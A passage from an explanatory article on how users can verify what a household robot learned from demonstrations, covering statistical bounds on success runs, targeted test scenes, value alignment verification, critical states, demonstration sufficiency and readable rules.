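Augmented reality can help during the demonstration too. In *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) showed novices the arm's joint limits and possible collisions with itself while they guided it. In a study of 36 people, the display made demonstrations faster and more successful, and the benefit lasted into a second task without it. Users can't check what the robot has learned with this kind of feedback, because it only shows what the arm can do.

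### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the robot delivers the mug correctly ten times out of ten. It could still have a substantial failure rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for the highest rate that is compatible with $n$ trials and no failures:

$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

They were writing about side effects in small medical trials, but the same mathematics applies to robots. If the robot fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to $\alpha$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

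| Successes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this shortcut for drug safety. One failure in ten runs would raise the limit from 26% to 39%.

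Few people at home will do 59 test runs, which would take about two hours at two minutes each, including the time to put everything back. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that even researchers often do fewer than 50. Its method gives a slightly tighter limit on the failure rate from the same runs by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. If that number were 0.5, ten successes in ten runs would put the failure rate at no more than 21%, although a different number would give a different limit.

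These calculations are valid only if the runs are independent and happen under the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how many runs to do and how to choose the starting positions. They warn against testing until there are enough successes, which is probably what many users would do. A robot that fails half the time will eventually succeed three times in a row, after 14 runs on average. Conditions can also change during testing, for instance if the sun sets and the camera's view darkens.

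Counting successes also hides near misses. A mug that passes 21 cm from the laptop and one that passes 40 cm away both count as successes, though the first comes much closer to breaking the user's limit. Vincent and colleagues therefore also provide bounds on measured quantities, which cover the worst outcomes as well as the average.

Most importantly, the result applies only to scenes like those in the test. After fifty-nine successes with the fruit bowl behind the coaster, a user still knows almost nothing about what the robot will do when someone moves the coaster and leaves the bowl.

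### One scene instead of many repeats

Users can learn far more from a scene in which two possible goals lead to different behaviour than from repeating a familiar one. Suppose a user thinks the robot is equally likely to be following the coaster or the bowl. In the original layout, a robot following either one puts the mug on the coaster 95% of the time, so 59 successes leave the user's belief at 50%. If the user then moves only the coaster, a robot that follows the coaster still succeeds 95% of the time, while one that follows the bowl might succeed 2% of the time by accident. One success in this scene raises the user's belief that the robot is following the coaster to 98%.

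The coffee task has several conditions, and a good test scene for each is one where the robot could do its job more easily by breaking that condition.

| Test scene | What a robot without the condition might do |
|---|---|
| The laptop is directly between the mug and the coaster | Carry the mug over the laptop |
| A person sits beside the shortest route | Pass closer than 40 cm |
| The coaster is at the edge of the arm's reach | Tilt the mug to reach it |
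| The laptop and seated people block every acceptable route | Carry the mug anyway |

Four runs like these would show the user more about what the robot learned than dozens of repeats of the original scene. They would not give a reliable failure rate, because a robot that has not learned a condition may still meet it once by chance.

The hard part is thinking of the right scenes to test. A user who never noticed the fruit bowl has no reason to move the coaster away from it. Vincent and colleagues point out that people often misjudge which new settings will cause a robot to fail, so it would help if software could suggest the tests.

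### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest test that separates robots that have learned the user's goal from those that haven't. They compare it to a driving test. By their definition, a robot with policy $\pi$ matches the user's reward function $R$ to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if:

$$V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi}_R(s)\le\epsilon \quad\text{for every state } s$$

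$V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward, under the user's reward function, that the best possible behaviour would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ is the total the robot would collect. The condition must hold in every state, so good average performance is not enough.

One kind of test asks the robot which of two movements scores higher under its own reward function. In the first mug example, a user whose weights were 1 for distance from the laptop and 2 for uprightness ranked the level route round the laptop first, the level route over it second, and the tilted route round it last. Call the robot's weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The two level routes differ only in distance, by 0.35, so the robot agrees that the route round the laptop is better if $0.35\,w_1>0$. The level route over the laptop has 0.35 less distance than the tilted route but 1 × 0.5 more uprightness, so the robot agrees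 about that pair if:

$$0.5\,w_2>0.35\,w_1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_2>0.7\,w_1$$

A robot with weights of 1 and 2 passes both questions, while one with weights of 1 and 0.5 fails the second. The answers do not determine the exact weights, but any robot that passes both questions ranks the three routes as the user does. Checking a reward function can therefore take fewer questions than learning one.

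In a small grid world where the robot must reach a goal without entering water, Brown and colleagues showed that two such comparisons are enough to verify any rational robot, one that always chooses what scores highest under its own reward function. In a driving simulation, they reduced 100 preferences from a simulated person to a six-question test that made no mistakes on their set of robots. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was right 72% of the time.

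The proofs require the robot's reward function to be a weighted sum of features that the robot and the user share. Many household robots will instead have a network that turns images into movements, with no reward function to examine. A tester can then only see what the robot does in selected states. Brown and colleagues note that a correct action in one of these states does not prove that the robot has the right goal, because it might act differently the next time.

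A household user would also have to express enough preferences for the software to build the test. The effort seems worthwhile mainly if the user can reuse the test, for example after an update to the robot's software.

### Showing the moments that matter

For much of a movement, it hardly matters exactly what the robot does next, but at a few moments it matters a great deal. The 2018 method from Huang and colleagues finds these critical states and shows the user how the robot would act in them. A state counts as critical if the robot expects the best action to do much better than the average one:

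$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the robot expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $t$ is a threshold. Suppose the robot can move the mug in four directions. Over an empty part of the table, the expected rewards are 10, 9, 9 and 8, so the difference between the highest and the average is 1. Beside the laptop, they are 10, −20, −20 and −20, so the difference is 22.5. With a threshold of 5, the user would see only the moment beside the laptop.

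In a first study, 72 people recruited online judged programs that played the video game Pong. Those who saw a program take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it significantly less than those who saw only correct actions. But trust did not drop significantly when the states shown left out an important one or included an unimportant one. This is a concern for household robots, because their worst mistakes may involve something they have not learned to treat as important.

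In a second study, 60 people compared two simulated cars that crashed about equally often, although one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Participants saw either ten critical states from each car, a minute of ordinary driving, or random states. They then said when they would take control. Only those who had seen critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the worse car. They also rated the better car higher, but the difference was mostly not significant.

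Critical states can therefore help people decide when to rely on a robot, but users have to work out what the robot has failed to learn. A robot that had learned nothing about people would show moments near the laptop, and the user would have to notice that none of them involved a person. The method also requires a robot that scores or ranks its possible actions, which a movement primitive does not do.

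A robot can instead select whole scenes for the user to watch. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, had a simulated self-driving car choose the scenes most likely to help a person infer its reward function. A cautious car and an aggressive one look the same on an empty road but behave differently when they have to merge near another car.

A single scene would have been enough for people who reasoned perfectly, because every other reward function under consideration would have produced at least a slightly different path, but real people can't detect such small differences. The researchers therefore tried several models of how people draw conclusions and tested the resulting examples on 161 people online. Participants watched the car, then chose which of four paths it would take in each of six new scenes. In the best model, people rule out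 a reward function only if its path looks clearly different from the one they saw. Participants who saw examples from this model predicted the car's path significantly better than those who saw the single scene.

Participants' performance correlated with whether the examples covered the car's different strategies (0.83), but had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.03). People who had seen the car merge behind another vehicle but never in front did worse on scenes where it would merge in front than people who had seen neither. They apparently assumed the car always did what they had seen. When the researchers made sure the examples covered every strategy, participants did better than those who watched random scenes, though the difference was only just significant ($p=0.049$).

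For the coffee task, this suggests showing users the robot moving past the laptop on each side. A user who has seen it use only the near side may conclude that it always will, and wrongly correct it. The method assumes that users already know which features the robot considers. It helps them predict what the robot will do, but they still have to compare those predictions with what they want.

### When the robot has seen enough

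A robot could also estimate for itself whether it needs more teaching. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the estimate on regret, which is how far the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible:

$$\text{regret}=\frac{V^*_R-V^{\text{robot}}_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

The denominator compares the best behaviour with random behaviour, so a regret of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. If the best behaviour earns 100, random behaviour 20 and the robot 84, the regret is 16/80, or 0.2. The demonstrations $D$ are sufficient when:

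$$P(\text{regret}\le\epsilon\mid D)\ge\alpha$$

The robot doesn't know the user's reward function $R$, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws many reward functions that fit the demonstrations, with the more probable ones appearing more often.
2. It calculates what its regret would be if each of these were the true one.
3. It sorts the results and finds a value that at least 95% of them should not exceed, with a margin for sampling error.
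4. If this value is below the user's threshold, it reports that it has enough demonstrations.

The robot does not have to be certain what the user wants. In the earlier example with two equally short routes, three far passes made the robot 85% sure that the user cared about the laptop. That is enough if the robot plans to take the far route, since a user who doesn't care about the laptop would be no worse off. The remaining doubt would matter if it planned to take the near route.

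A simpler rule is to stop demonstrating once new demonstrations no longer change the robot's behaviour. Trinh and colleagues found that this rule was much less accurate than their own method in simulation, because consecutive demonstrations may contain the same information. Their method usually judged correctly whether the robot had learned enough, and stayed over 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

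They also had 11 people teach simulated robots through an online interface. The method stopped after people had demonstrated what to do in 22% of the states in a grid world and 25% in a driving task, while two simpler stopping rules required 45% to 69%. On a five-point scale, participants rated the resulting behaviour 4.31 in the grid world and 4.15 in the driving task, compared with 3.00 to 4.00 for the other rules, but these differences were not significant. The method therefore saved people work, but the study was too small to show that they liked the resulting behaviour more.

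The guarantee depends on the robot having the right features. Without a feature for distance from people, the robot may report that it has learned enough even though it would still carry coffee right past someone. The calculation also averages over the starting situations the designer specified, so it can miss situations the designer left out and rare failures that barely affect the average.

### Rules the user can read

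A robot that stores its task as constraints or short temporal rules can simply show them to the user. After the first three coffee passes, for example, it might list these:

- Keep the mug upright.
- Stay at least 24 cm from the laptop.
- Pass on the near side of the laptop.
- Stay within 30 cm of the tabletop.

The user can delete the last two without running a test. They would find it harder to notice that the list doesn't mention people, just as participants in the Pong study reacted little to missing critical states. The robot could help by also listing what it would ignore, such as "people, the apple and the bowl".

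A list of rules is good evidence of what the robot learned only if the robot plans its movements from those rules. A language model could write a plausible description of a network's behaviour that has no effect on that behaviour. The robot also has to apply the words in the rules as the user does. For example, it might classify a tablet as a laptop when the user would not. Even if both conditions hold, trying out the most important rules in real scenes would be sensible.

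Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tested feedback that compares what a user meant to teach with what the robot learned. Mental model mismatch is the difference between how a user thinks the robot learns and how it does learn. In the study, 150 people online taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle with coloured tokens of various shapes and sizes. In each round, participants showed the robot three tokens and typed what they were trying to teach. If the three tokens all had different colours, the robot learned the concept "unique colors", whatever the participant had typed.

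A language model matched the typed intention to the robot's list of concepts, and the software calculated a mismatch score:

$$S=1-\frac{\text{concepts both intended and learned}}{\text{concepts learned}}$$

In one of the researchers' examples, a user wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens, so the robot learned "small" and the score was 1, a complete mismatch. In another, the user wanted to teach different shapes and colours, but the robot learned only about colours. The researchers score this as 0.5, although their formula gives $1-1/1=0$. Dividing by the number of concepts intended would give 0.5. The difference matters for verification because the formula as written does not count anything the robot failed to learn, as long as it learned something else that the user intended.

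Participants who received feedback based on this score taught 80.9% of the concepts, compared with 73.4% for those told only whether the robot had learned anything and 68.3% for those given neither kind of feedback. The difference between the first two groups was barely significant on a one-sided test. The first group did not report understanding the robot any better, and all three groups were very frustrated. Users may learn from a score that something went wrong, but not what. Naming the concept the robot had learned would probably be more useful, but this also requires a list that contains the right concepts.

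### Checking a robot at home

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave people a task and so knew in advance what the robot should have learned, whereas at home only the user knows. As of August 2026, Moorman and colleagues had published a protocol for a home study that would come closer to this situation. They plan to recruit caregivers of older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, who have no background in robotics or computer science. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms in the Aware Home, a research house at Georgia Tech.

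One group will make three visits. On the first, participants will practise dividing tasks into skills and watch videos of an expert's solutions. On the second, they will teach the robot assigned tasks with physical replay, augmented reality and language-model feedback, and on the third they will choose their own tasks. The other group will skip the first visit. The researchers will compare how well the robots perform and how closely participants' predictions match that performance.

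The third visit should be especially informative, because participants will judge whether the robot has learned a task they defined. To help them, the language model will generate questions until the task description is detailed enough for it to give useful feedback. But the group that gets the training will also have had an extra session with the robot. Although the researchers plan to adjust for the number of visits and the time spent teaching, it may still be hard to tell whether any advantage comes from the expert's videos or just from practice.
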